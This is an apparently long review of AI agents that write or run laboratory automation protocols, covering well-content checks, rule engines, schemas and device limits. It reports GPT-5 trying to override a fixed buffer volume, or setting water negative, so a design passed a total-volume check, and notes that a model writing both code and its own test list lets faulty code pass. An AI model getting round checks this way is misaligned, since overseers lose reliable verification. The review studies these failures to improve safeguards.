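contents = {well: {} for well in wells}     # every well starts empty

for liquid, well, amount in transfers:      # taken from the run log
    held = contents[well]
    held[liquid] = held.get(liquid, 0) + amount

for well in wells:                          # just before heating
    if contents[well] != expected[well]:
        raise RuntimeError(f"{well} holds {contents[well]}, "
                           f"but needs {expected[well]}")
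```

The first sample well should contain 15 µL of master mix and 5 µL of sample 1. A no-template control should contain 15 µL of master mix and 5 µL of water. The table compares this test with two simpler ones.

| Program | No well is empty | Every well holds 20 µL | Every well holds the expected liquids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | passes |
| No master mix | passes | stops | stops |
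| No sample DNA | passes | stops | stops |
| No transfers | stops | stops | stops |
| Water in place of sample DNA | passes | passes | stops |

The simplest test catches only the program with no transfers, because 5 µL of DNA is enough to make a well count as full.

The names of the liquids also have to be specific enough to tell samples apart. If the record lists every sample as "DNA", a program that puts sample 1 into all five wells will pass, whereas numbering the samples in the record will make it fail.

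The program above covers only additions. When a robot draws liquid out of a mixture, as in a dilution series, the software has to subtract each ingredient in proportion:

amount of ingredient removed = volume drawn × (volume of that ingredient / total volume in the well)

If a well holds 15 µL of master mix and 5 µL of DNA, drawing 10 µL removes 7.5 µL of master mix and 2.5 µL of DNA, assuming the liquids are evenly mixed. If the code leaves out the mixing step, the calculation will still give these amounts, but the real ones may be quite different.

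The record also reflects only what the code commanded, so it will be wrong if someone puts a tube of water where sample 3 should be or if the tip draws up air.

The test also depends on who writes the list of expected contents. Suppose a model writes a qPCR program that adds only DNA and water, leaving out the master mix the reaction needs, and then writes the list for the test. If the list leaves out master mix too, it will call for 5 µL of sample 1 in the first well. The program delivers that, so the faulty code passes. This may be worse than having no test, because the laboratory now has a report that every well is correct.

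If the code omits a reagent with probability p, and the list omits it too with probability q in those cases, then

P(undetected omission) = p × q

Suppose p is 2%. If the list comes from an independent source that also misses the reagent 2% of the time, about one program in 2,500 has an undetected omission. If the same model writes both the program and the list, and nine times out of ten leaves the same reagent off the list, about one program in 56 does. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show that an independent list matters far more than the details of the tracking software.

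The list could come from the reagent kit's instructions or from a template that a biologist writes once for all qPCR experiments. The template would state that every reaction needs 15 µL of master mix and 5 µL of sample, control DNA or water. The number of samples would come from the scientist's request, since a template can't determine whether there should be five or six.

### Conditions before and after a command

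UniLabOS, from the Chinese company DP Technology and several university partners, keeps a broader record. It stores fixed limits for each vessel and instrument, such as maximum volume, and a current state, which can include volume, temperature and whether it is in use (*UniLabOS*, 2025). It treats moving material as a separate kind of operation, with conditions before and after the move.

Before a transfer, the software checks that a route exists, that the transfer stays within the limits, and that no other task has reserved the equipment. After the transfer, it updates the record only once the device confirms that it has finished and, where a suitable sensor exists, the sensor confirms the result. If confirmation fails, the software restores the previous record and reports an error.

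The check afterwards is meant to catch cases where a well's contents don't match the commands, but how well it works depends on the hardware. With an open-loop robot such as the OT-2 and no extra sensor, UniLabOS could still record 15 µL in a well that received only air.

For pipetting, the developers built four combined commands (transfer, add, remove and mix) from PyLabRobot's basic ones. A simulator tracks volumes before the run, and another program looks for collisions. The developers argue that the shorter commands let language models write correct workflows "with high reliability", but they give no success rate.

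The developers demonstrated the system in four settings. In one, a chemistry station carried out a two-step synthesis and purification that yielded 5.3 g of the intended product. The software turned an abstract recipe into pump and valve commands by looking up how the equipment was connected, so the recipe's author couldn't leave out a valve command. The yield is good evidence that the reagents reached the reaction. In a battery laboratory, one station kept working while another was disconnected from the network. These demonstrations are useful tests of coordination, but they didn't measure how often a model-written protocol lacked a step. The developers leave measuring the agent's reliability to future work.

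They also argue that the system keeps the physical run within safe limits even if an agent's plan is flawed. That is plausible for collisions and equipment conflicts, but a run can stay within those limits and still be useless, for example if it heats an empty plate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BioProAgent*, describe a stricter barrier between the model and the instruments, published in March 2026. A rule engine, which is ordinary code, checks every command against limits and preconditions for 22 instruments. For example:

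- The source must hold more than the requested volume, plus the liquid at the bottom that the tip can't reach.
- The robot can't add a reagent to a sealed plate.
- The lid of a thermocycler must be hotter than the reaction, to prevent condensation.

If a command breaks a serious rule, the software blocks the program and moves the model into a repair stage. The model can't skip this stage or declare the program finished. In one example, the model wrote a program that sealed a plate and then added a reagent to it. The rule engine rejected the program, and the model put the two steps in the right order.

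These rules would stop a robot from drawing liquid out of an empty tube. The thermocycler rule concerns the lid temperature, not the wells, so on its own it wouldn't stop the machine from heating an empty plate.

The group tested BioProAgent's repairs on 30 programs with planted errors. Ten referred to a reagent or container that didn't exist, ten exceeded a safety limit, and ten had steps in an impossible order. BioProAgent fixed 27 of the 30 (90%) using Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small and fast model. None of the planted errors was a deleted step, so the test doesn't show how well BioProAgent restores missing steps.

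The group's score for physical compliance has a similar limitation:

compliance = max(0, 1 − 0.2H − 0.05W)

where H is the number of violations serious enough to halt the run and W is the number of warnings. Leaving out a step usually breaks no rule, and an empty program would score a perfect 1. On 41 code-writing tasks, Gemini 3 Flash working without BioProAgent scored 0.996 for compliance. On a separate measure of whether the steps and their settings were complete and correct, it scored only 0.287. With BioProAgent, compliance fell slightly to 0.956, but the second score rose to 0.610. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's high compliance to simple, cautious code. A laboratory that looked only at rule violations would have picked the worse programs.

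### A forgotten beaker and a balance that may need zeroing

The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), from the University of North Carolina, gives the model even larger building blocks. Engineers define tasks such as fetching a container or mixing colours, and a protocol is a network of these tasks. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, May 2026) added an AI agent to EOS that builds the network from a request in ordinary language.

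A validator checks that the devices exist, that every setting is within its permitted range, and that no tasks have circular dependencies. It returns all the errors together, whereas the PRISM simulation stopped at the first collision. The agent then revises the protocol until it passes or the agent reaches its step limit.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 63 of 65 protocols (97%) correctly at the first attempt. The abstract links this figure to three simulated laboratories, but all 65 trials took place in one of them, a virtual laboratory that mixes coloured liquids. One of the two failures was a missing line in the Python code for the optimiser, the program that chooses the next colour mixture. In the other, the protocol omitted the step of fetching a beaker before mixing the colours.

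The validator apparently accepted this protocol, since its listed checks don't cover whether a beaker is in place. A precondition on the mixing task would have caught the omission. The request called for "a dynamically assigned beaker" but didn't mention fetching one. In the 30 trials where the request did mention fetching a beaker, the agent never left that step out. AutoLabs likewise omitted cooling much more often when the request didn't ask for it, although a single failure with EOS is not enough to establish a pattern.

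One missing task in 65 protocols is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The tasks are also much larger than pipetting commands. Most of the colour-mixing protocols had only seven tasks, and they used beakers instead of 96-well plates, so the trials don't show how often the agent would miss a well.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report the other two laboratories separately. In a simulated chemistry laboratory, the agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, chose the same tasks as existing code for two short protocols. It also closely matched the code for a 15-task purification campaign, but optimised only yield, whereas the original code also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. When the group allowed the agent to ask questions, it asked about the goals, which the request hadn't specified. Asking is probably the best response when only the scientist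 can supply the missing information.

In the third laboratory, the agent had to weigh a vial. It chose the right equipment in all ten trials and ignored several irrelevant instruments. However, the group notes in its error analysis that the agent assumed the balance did not need zeroing. If the balance did need zeroing, the reading could be wrong without any error message. The agent may therefore have missed a step despite scoring 100% on this task.

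### Restoring a step that the protocol lacks

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that tries to repair the written protocol before writing any code. It first looks for missing steps, wrong values, vague instructions and contradictions. It then proposes the smallest repair it can and checks the result against the original. It can repeat this up to 12 times.

The group deleted one important step from each of 500 biology protocols. One deleted step would have stopped a labelling reaction before the cells were washed. The systems had to identify the kind of error and repair the protocol.

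| System | Identified a missing step (%) | Repair score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 69.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 79.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent | 81.8 | 39.3 |
| LabCompiler | 80.0 | 39.1 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 93.8 | 44.4 |

Both versions of LabCompiler use DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The version with memory can also use lessons drawn from 400 earlier protocols and their corrections, with 100 protocols for each kind of error.

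The best system recognised that a step was missing in almost 94% of the protocols but fully restored it in fewer than half. A full repair earns two points, a partial repair one and a failed repair none, so a score of 44.4 means that at most 44.4% of the repairs were fully correct. A warning still helps if a biologist can supply the missing step, but it is much less useful in an unattended laboratory.

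The detection rate may also be inflated. Every protocol in the test contained exactly one of four kinds of error, so random guessing would score 25%. The test included no error-free protocols, so it doesn't measure how often LabCompiler would report a missing step in a complete protocol.

Repeated checking did little to help repair missing steps. In a test on 100 protocols with each kind of error, it raised the repair score for missing steps from 38.1 to 39.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The score for contradictions rose from 53.2 to 63.6, probably because both conflicting statements appear in the protocol, whereas a deleted step may leave few clues. LabCompiler also avoids adding anything that the protocol's context doesn't support. This prevents invented steps, but it may also block some correct repairs.

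The group also collected 259 protocols containing genuine mistakes by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition. LabCompiler identified the kind of error in 54.4% of them, or 76.8% with memory, compared with 43.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone. The memory therefore helps with real mistakes as well as the researchers' artificial ones. Li and colleagues don't report missing steps separately for these protocols.

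After the repair, LabCompiler turns the protocol into a graph of operations that shows the materials each one uses and the operations it depends on. It then applies fixed rules to convert the graph into 26 standard actions. In the group's example, an instruction to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well becomes 17 transfers, one per well, each with a named liquid, a destination and a volume.

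This is enough to calculate a plate's contents for the eight-well test, but the group doesn't describe adding up the transfers. The listed checks on individual devices require at least one cycle and an explicit temperature program for three stand-alone thermocyclers, and cover details such as plate format and wavelengths for the fluorescence readers. Neither check covers whether the wells contain anything. PyLabRobot connects the software to 35 of the 45 supported devices, so its volume trackers might add some protection during pipetting.

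### The same model with and without an abstraction

In a test on 100 protocols, LabCompiler produced code that passed the device checks for 63.3% of the automated parts, compared with 29.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone. It scored 53.8 out of 100 for how faithfully the code followed the experiment, compared with 25.5. The test doesn't show how much of these gains came from abstraction, because LabCompiler also repairs protocols and uses rules to choose devices.

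The fidelity score also gives zero to any part without working code. Dividing fidelity by the share of parts that worked gives the average for working code:

LabCompiler: 53.8 / 0.633 ≈ 85

DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone: 25.5 / 0.294 ≈ 87

Much more of the code written with LabCompiler worked, but working code was therefore about equally faithful with and without the system. As with simulator pass rates, a higher share of working code doesn't necessarily mean that the working code is more complete.

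Li and colleagues also removed individual parts of the system and kept the rest the same, using 50 protocols for each comparison.

| Part removed | What the score measures | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of the experiment | Required operations present, none invented | 88.6 | 96.4 |
| Graph of the experiment | Relations between operations preserved | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Grouping of related actions | Automated parts with valid device code (%) | 49.5 | 59.6 |

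The first row is the most relevant to missing steps. When the model described the experiment as a graph before the software converted it into standard actions, fewer operations seem to have been lost or invented. Language models gave these scores, but human experts who rescored 30% of the outputs got averages within two points of theirs. Both versions used the same 26 actions, so the comparison shows the value of an intermediate description but not whether standard actions are better than raw instrument commands.

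Liu and colleagues also ran some models with and without BioProAgent, and their results are mixed.

| Model and test | Alone | In BioProAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: steps and settings in 41 programs | 0.287 | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning: planted errors fixed | 22 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning: planted errors fixed | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning: long protocols completed | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
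| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning: long protocols completed | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

BioProAgent helped the smaller model a great deal but made both reasoning models worse at long protocols. The group thinks this is because these models write thousands of words of reasoning at every stage, which fills their context window until they stop following the required format. Software designed around one model may therefore make a stronger one perform worse.

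In a separate test, BioProAgent ran without its rule engine and scientific review, and compliance on the 41 programs fell from 0.956 to 0.902. Each serious violation lowers the score by 0.2, so the drop equals roughly one extra serious violation in every four programs. The rules seem to prevent some errors, but the test removed both checks at once, so the drop may not be due to the rules alone. Compliance also doesn't measure missing steps.

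Choi and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by testing GPT-5 with and without their rule engine, but the same engine had produced the answer key.

A fairer experiment would give one model the same qPCR requests with three sets of commands: raw instrument commands, commands with common names, and commands with common names that also have preconditions and track the contents of each well. The model would get the same number of attempts with each set. A biologist would write down the expected contents of every well in advance, and the researchers would count missing transfers, lid commands and fluorescence readings separately. The experiment would also have to be larger than the ones above. Detecting a fall in the share of incomplete protocols from 10% to 5% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 430 protocols in each condition.

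## OpenAI and Ginkgo: the model designs plates and does not write robot code

LabCompiler and BioProAgent still depend on a language model for the sequence of steps. In a project that OpenAI and the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks published in February 2026, the model chose only what went into each well. Ginkgo's employees had already written the program that moves the liquids and runs the instruments.

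The project used cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The main ingredient is lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, which can still make protein from DNA. A reaction also needs DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, amino acids, an energy source and the building blocks of RNA. The test protein, sfGFP, glows green, so a fluorescence reader can measure how much of it each well contains. GPT-5's task was to find the recipe with the lowest cost per gram of protein.

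The main account is *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Everyone who wrote it is a current or former employee of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the work, and Ginkgo sells the automation. They did not set out to compare this arrangement with model-written robot code, and GPT-5 wrote none during the project, so the results can't show whether the arrangement led to fewer omissions than generated scripts would have.

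### From a list of volumes to a fluorescence reading

GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, each as a JSON file, a text format for structured data. A sample reaction in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the published code for this part of the system, looks like this in simplified form:

```text
sample 71, experimental
    ribose          1,200 nL
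    HEPES buffer      750 nL
    glucose           150 nL
    (13 more reagents)
    water             600 nL
```

The 17 volumes are in nanolitres, or thousandths of a microlitre, and add up to 11 µL. The file doesn't mention a pipette, a lid or an instrument.

Software then compares the file with a schema, a formal description of what a valid design looks like. Ginkgo wrote the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. It has three parts:

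| Part of the schema | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Plate | plate format and layout, reserved columns, number and position of controls |
| Sample | number of replicates of each recipe |
| Reagent list | whether each reagent is available and each volume is allowed |

A standard plate holds 78 recipes with four replicates each, which takes 312 wells. Another 48 wells hold purified sfGFP for calibration, leaving 24 for positive and negative controls.

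If the design passes, more of Ginkgo's software converts it into a run on Catalyst, the company's orchestrator. Catalyst controls a set of Reconfigurable Automation Carts, each with one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between them. For each reaction well, the workflow goes as follows:

1. A bulk dispenser adds 2 µL of base buffer, which contains salts and amino acids.
2. An acoustic dispenser, which moves tiny droplets with sound, adds the 11 µL that GPT-5 specified.
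3. A liquid handler adds 2 µL of DNA.
4. The bulk dispenser adds 5 µL of lysate and shakes the plate.
5. A plate reader takes a first measurement, to confirm that the lysate and the calibration protein are there.
6. The sealed plate goes into an incubator at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours.
7. A dispenser dilutes the reactions, and another reader measures their fluorescence.

Software uses the calibration wells to convert the fluorescence into grams of protein per litre and sends the results to GPT-5. The model analyses them, writes a notebook entry explaining its reasoning, and designs the next batch.

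### Steps that GPT-5 could not leave out

GPT-5 decides only the contents of the second step. It can't omit the base buffer, DNA, lysate, incubation or final reading, because the workflow includes them whatever the design. It also can't send a plate to a closed instrument, as most of the models in the PRISM experiments did, because a person has already set the order of the plate moves.

The software also generates the reagent transfers from the design. If the design lists glucose, the run includes a glucose transfer, provided the conversion software works. In systems where the model writes the script, it can leave out a reagent that is in the plan.

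In the eight-well PCR example, a workflow of this kind would add master mix to every reaction, which would prevent both the plate without master mix and the plate with no liquid. An error in the workflow itself would spoil every plate, so someone would probably notice it early.

### Two faulty plates out of 480

OpenAI wanted the schema to prevent "paper experiments", the term *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses for designs that look plausible in writing but that robots can't carry out. A design can be physically possible and still lack something the reaction needs. In one case, GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand, and the resulting design put only glucose and ribose in every well. The plate made no protein because the reactions had no building blocks for RNA.

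Missing reagents caused this silent failure, and the schema had accepted the design. The wells were as useless as empty ones, even though the fixed workflow would still have added buffer, DNA and lysate.

A rule requiring certain reagents in every well could reject useful recipes, because experiments like this one often leave out a reagent on purpose. The cheapest recipe in the project replaced GMP, one of the four RNA building blocks in the earlier benchmark recipe, with guanine and ribose. A rule that every reaction must contain GMP would have rejected it. It would be safer to apply the rule to the plate, for example by flagging any design in which no well contains RNA building blocks. That would have caught the glucose-and-ribose plate without restricting individual recipes.

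The other faulty plate had too much liquid. According to Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed 2 µL of base buffer to make room for more reagents, and the reactions exceeded their 20 µL limit. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, described the error slightly differently, saying that the model set the volume of water to a negative number. Either change can get past a check on the total volume. For example, 12 µL of reagents and −1 µL of water add up to 11 µL, but a dispenser can't remove water, so the well receives 12 µL. According to Scientific American, Ginkgo's staff saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified. The team later changed the schema to block the error.

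Two bad plates out of 480 is about 0.4%. Smith and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to the schema, which is plausible, but they had no plates without it for comparison. The count also covers only fundamental flaws that people discovered after the run. If GPT-5 had accidentally left a reagent out of one recipe, its four wells would have produced little protein, and the mistake would have looked like an unsuccessful idea.

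The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed in each round because some failed validation, but it doesn't report how many the schema rejected. In the first three rounds, another language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, also critiqued and scored the valid designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and the team couldn't show that higher-scoring designs led to better experiments. This gives little support for using a general critique to find missing reagents, although the scoring didn't test that use.

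### Stocks and loading

The schema checks a reagent's name but not what is in the container, which a person fills. Ginkgo's employees prepared the stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the carts, and monitored the runs remotely.

Stock solutions caused the main execution problem in the report. In the first round, the standard deviation of replicates on the same plate sometimes exceeded 40% of their mean, and GPT-5's notebook entries included criticism of this variation. Staff diluted some stocks so that the acoustic dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others to reduce precipitation. When a dissolved ingredient precipitates, or comes out as a solid, the robot can deliver the right volume but too little of the reagent. After the changes, the median variation per plate was 17%.

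Replicates won't expose every such error. Spermidine, for example, is a cheap additive that was associated with higher yields in this project. If someone loaded water in place of the spermidine stock, all four replicates of every recipe would lack spermidine and their results would agree, so GPT-5 might conclude that it has no effect. The measurement before incubation wouldn't catch the mistake, because it detects lysate and calibration protein, not the small reagents.

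From the fourth round, GPT-5 also received the reagents' lot numbers, the yields of the control wells and a record of liquid-handling errors, which could help it recognise a bad batch or a failed transfer. Smith and colleagues give no total for those errors or for failed runs, so the two faulty designs do not show how often the whole system went wrong.

### What the six rounds achieved

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
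|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | no earlier results to draw on |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | data from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | some reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | internet access, data tools, a rival group's recipe, better DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | data from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | scoring against a rubric that experts had written |

Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 recipes for these rounds, but the separate counts add up to 28,008. With additional runs, the project covered more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in six months.

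The cheapest recipe made sfGFP for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 reported by Michael Jewett's group at Stanford. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the group's 2.39. These figures come from 2 mL tubes that people prepared by hand after the robots had screened the recipes, so they are good evidence that the recipe was complete but don't test the robots. The comparison uses the group's published numbers instead of a side-by-side run.

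GPT-5's share of the improvement is hard to isolate. The largest jump came in round 3, when the model gained several tools and Jewett's preprint while Ginkgo improved the DNA and lysate. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett told *Nature* the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. But before it was given the preprint, GPT-5 had already suggested the cheaper RNA building blocks that were central to Jewett's savings. One of the leading recipes worked only partly for other proteins. Of the twelve tested, six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size.

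### What the model could not try

GPT-5 could change which reagents went into a well and how much of each, within 11 µL, but not the order of addition, the temperature or the incubation time.

The workflow also fixed the amounts of lysate and DNA, which together made up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's recipe. The new recipes used 25% lysate where Jewett's used 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA where Jewett's used 8.7. The published figures make it possible to estimate how much this mattered:

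| Cost per litre of reaction | Jewett's recipe | Cheapest new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents | about $144 | about $79 |
| Lysate and DNA | about $1,532 | about $1,204 |
| Total | $1,676 | about $1,283 |

About five sixths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, and the workflow's designers appear to have chosen those amounts. GPT-5's recipes still had to produce more protein from less of both, which is an achievement. But a model free to vary these two ingredients, the most expensive ones, might have found an even cheaper recipe.

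A list of volumes can't express a change to the cloning procedure, which is what produced the gains in OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*. A new way of joining the pieces of DNA improved cloning efficiency 2.6-fold, a new way of getting the DNA into bacteria improved it 36-fold, and the two together improved it 79-fold. Human scientists carried out those steps, so nobody had to program a robot for them. Under a schema like Ginkgo's, the model could have described both ideas in its notebook but couldn't have tested them until an engineer built a new workflow.

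Building such a workflow takes skilled work. Two Ginkgo employees wrote the Catalyst protocols, and four wrote the schema and the code connecting it to the laboratory. Smith and colleagues don't say how long this took. If it took weeks, as setting up a single robot experiment can at PNNL, that would be little work for a workflow that will run 580 plates, but a great deal for an experiment that someone will run once.

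### Whether to accept the limit

Smith and colleagues defend the restriction by saying it kept GPT-5 exploring biology instead of writing and debugging robot protocols. The argument is convincing for this project because the scientific question was which mixture works best, the procedure hardly needed to change, and one tested workflow could serve every plate. The limits could also be loosened. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents, and staff bought those they could find and added them to the list. Several ended up in the best recipes. *AI Agent-Driven Biochemical Optimization* (2026), a blog post by a Ginkgo employee, compares the model to a new graduate student who is eager but inexperienced. The comparison is fair, and it supports the restriction, since a student like that should start with a limited set of choices.

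The argument against the limit is that most laboratory work isn't like this. In *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty compares automation built for one workflow to a subway, which is efficient along a fixed route, but says scientists at the bench can change their experiment every day. Shetty expects future laboratories to use some agents to write protocols and others to verify them.

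By June 2026, Ginkgo's scientists were using AI to translate experimental designs into robot instructions, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Chowdhry's *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* reports that the company's platform can connect to agents that write protocols. Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab powered by autonomous lab infrastructure* describes an agent called EstiMate, which lets customers of the cloud laboratory submit a protocol in ordinary language and assesses whether the available instruments can run it. Instruments may be able to run a protocol even if it is missing steps.

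Ginkgo could also give the model more freedom without letting it write the whole protocol. If the schema had required fields for lysate volume, incubation temperature and incubation time, GPT-5 could have varied all three, and a design that left one blank would have failed validation. Each new field would need a range that the instruments can handle and a workflow that uses the value correctly. This would suit experiments that vary a known procedure. If a procedure had a new kind of step, a person or a model would still have to write that step into the workflow, and could make the omissions there that the schema had ruled out.

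## The Model Hardware Standard: device limits enforced outside the model

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification for letting AI agents send commands to laboratory instruments, even in the middle of an experiment. GPT-5 never did this at Ginkgo. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed MHS with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026. An agent that chooses commands during a run can respond to a problem nobody planned for, but it can also choose a bad command. MHS guards against bad commands partly with limits that the instrument's software enforces whatever command the model sends.

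### From driver to reference file

Connecting a laboratory's instruments usually takes weeks or months, according to Anthropic, because each has its own programming interface. Under the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), every instrument gets a driver with the same basic commands. A "read" command returns a value, such as a temperature, and a "write" command sets one. The driver also describes the instrument in a standard format so agents can find it on the network.

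Some facts an agent needs, such as the weight of a robot arm, aren't in any code. The user adds them in ordinary language, by writing them down or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

An agent can reach the driver through the Model Context Protocol (an existing standard for connecting language models to other software), typed commands, or code files. A code file can chain commands for several devices and run them without the model reasoning at each step.

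Anthropic hasn't published the file format. Going by its description, the file for a thermocycler might contain something like this, with illustrative numbers:

```text
thermocycler
    read     block temperature, lid temperature, lid position
    write    block temperature    4 to 99 °C
             lid temperature      37 to 110 °C
             lid position         open or closed
    note     the arm can reach the plate only when the lid is open
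```

A driver can easily enforce the two temperature ranges, but the note about the lid is only advice to the agent until someone turns it into a check. In the PRISM experiments, the prompt contained the same advice, but five of the six models still sent the plate to a closed thermocycler.

Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after more safety evaluations. Two days after the announcement, *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the preview by the technology company noze, found no public specification, official code repository or written security model. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (2026), an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, found no independent security evaluation either. Anthropic does not appear to have released the standard openly by early December. Almost everything known about how well MHS works therefore comes from Anthropic and the partners it chose for the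 preview.

### Limits on a device and checks on an experiment

AutoLabs put its robot's maximum stirring speed in the model's instructions, where the model could overlook it. MHS puts limits of this kind in the driver. Virginie Ruetten, who runs a microscope through MHS at Janelia, gives the example of laser power. Too much would bleach the sample, so the driver rejects an excessive request even if the agent has concluded that the sample needs it. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes another example, in which the maker of a heavy robot arm limits the speeds and angles an AI may use.

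MBF Bioscience, which makes microscope software, is testing a driver with further protections. It validates all settings before the microscope starts recording and allows only a few to change during a run. It also sends an emergency stop straight to the hardware, ahead of any waiting commands.

These are improvements over a warning in a prompt. But a limit covers only commands that go through the driver, and it works only if the number someone entered is correct. A user who sets up a device by chatting with an agent would be wise to check the resulting limits against the manufacturer's manual.

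A missing reagent is a different kind of problem. A range limit compares a command with a permitted range, and a missing transfer produces no command to compare. Applied to the eight-well PCR example, the difference looks like this:

| Fault | Does a range limit stop it? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Block temperature set to 150 °C | yes | the limit itself |
| Plate sent to a closed thermocycler | no | a rule linking the arm to the lid |
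| No master mix in any well | no | a comparison with the expected contents |
| No transfers at all | no | a volume check before heating |

In the last case, every temperature in the program is within the thermocycler's range, and heating an empty plate doesn't damage the machine. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any record of what the wells contain, so a volume check would need separate software that tracks the liquid handler's transfers.

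### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Besides testing numerical ranges, the pilot team at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The plate reader's software had no programming interface, so the system operated it through its on-screen controls. Writing the drivers and the coordinating software took about eight hours, noze reports, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation.

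The team then caused six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved.

This is the best published evidence that an MHS installation can block a bad run before it starts. A missing or rotated plate isn't a setting on any instrument, so a range limit couldn't have caught it. The cameras probably did, so the result may be partly due to the team's own coordinating software rather than to the standard.

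Six successes are also a small sample. If each fault were an independent test of the same system, catching all six would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence. All six faults concerned the equipment, and none involved a well without its reagent, so the tests don't show whether the system would catch an empty plate that was correctly placed and oriented.

### The plate the agent threw away

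Next, the agent ran a dose-response experiment, in which the robot dilutes a substance step by step and the reader measures the response at each concentration. A coloured dye stood in for a drug. The agent judged the resulting curve by R², a measure of how well a fitted curve matches the data:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the curve) / (squared distances from the mean)

Both terms are sums over all the wells, and a perfect fit gives 1.

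The first plate started at 200 µg/mL. The readings at high concentrations were saturated, meaning that more dye no longer raised them, and R² fell below 0.9. Without human input, the agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100 µg/mL, repeated the experiment on a fresh plate and accepted the second curve.

An experienced scientist would probably have done the same, and the team had designed the system to make this kind of decision. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues persuasively that a laboratory should still require three separate permissions for it: to judge a measurement, to use up a plate, and to change the experiment. Throwing away a plate of dye wastes little, but the same decision could destroy the last of a patient's sample without breaking any device limit.

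A good R² is also weak evidence that every step took place. Suppose the robot prepares eight wells, starting at 100 µg/mL and halving the concentration each time by drawing from the previous well. The code leaves out the transfer from the third well to the fourth. The last five wells then contain no dye:

| Well | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (µg/mL) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
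| Actual (µg/mL) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the readings are proportional to the amount of dye, a straight line fitted to them still has an R² of about 0.99. The five missing values are small compared with the first three, so they hardly affect the fit. This plate would pass a threshold of 0.9 even though most of its wells are wrong. Comparing each well with its intended concentration would expose the error.

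Repeating an experiment can also hide a fault. If the robot failed to fill the top well on the first plate, the fit would be poor, and the agent might blame the concentration range. A successful second run would seem to confirm that explanation, and the first plate, which could have shown the real cause, would have been thrown away. Keeping a rejected plate until someone has found the cause would be an easy precaution.

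### Bubbles at Genentech and Tetsuwan

Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS for the BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for each of two liquids, comparing its transfers with an expert's on the same plate. It chose about 140 µL per second for water and 10 for a thick solution of the protein albumin. The company's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable, although the remaining error was about eleven times larger for albumin (0.181 against 0.016). Claude also recovered on its own from failed tip pickups and errors in detecting liquid.

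Claude handled bubbles badly. Bubbles change the volume in the tip, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and distort the final reading. When they caused an error, Claude treated it as a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which created more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical, and that the robot should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed that advice for the rest of the run.

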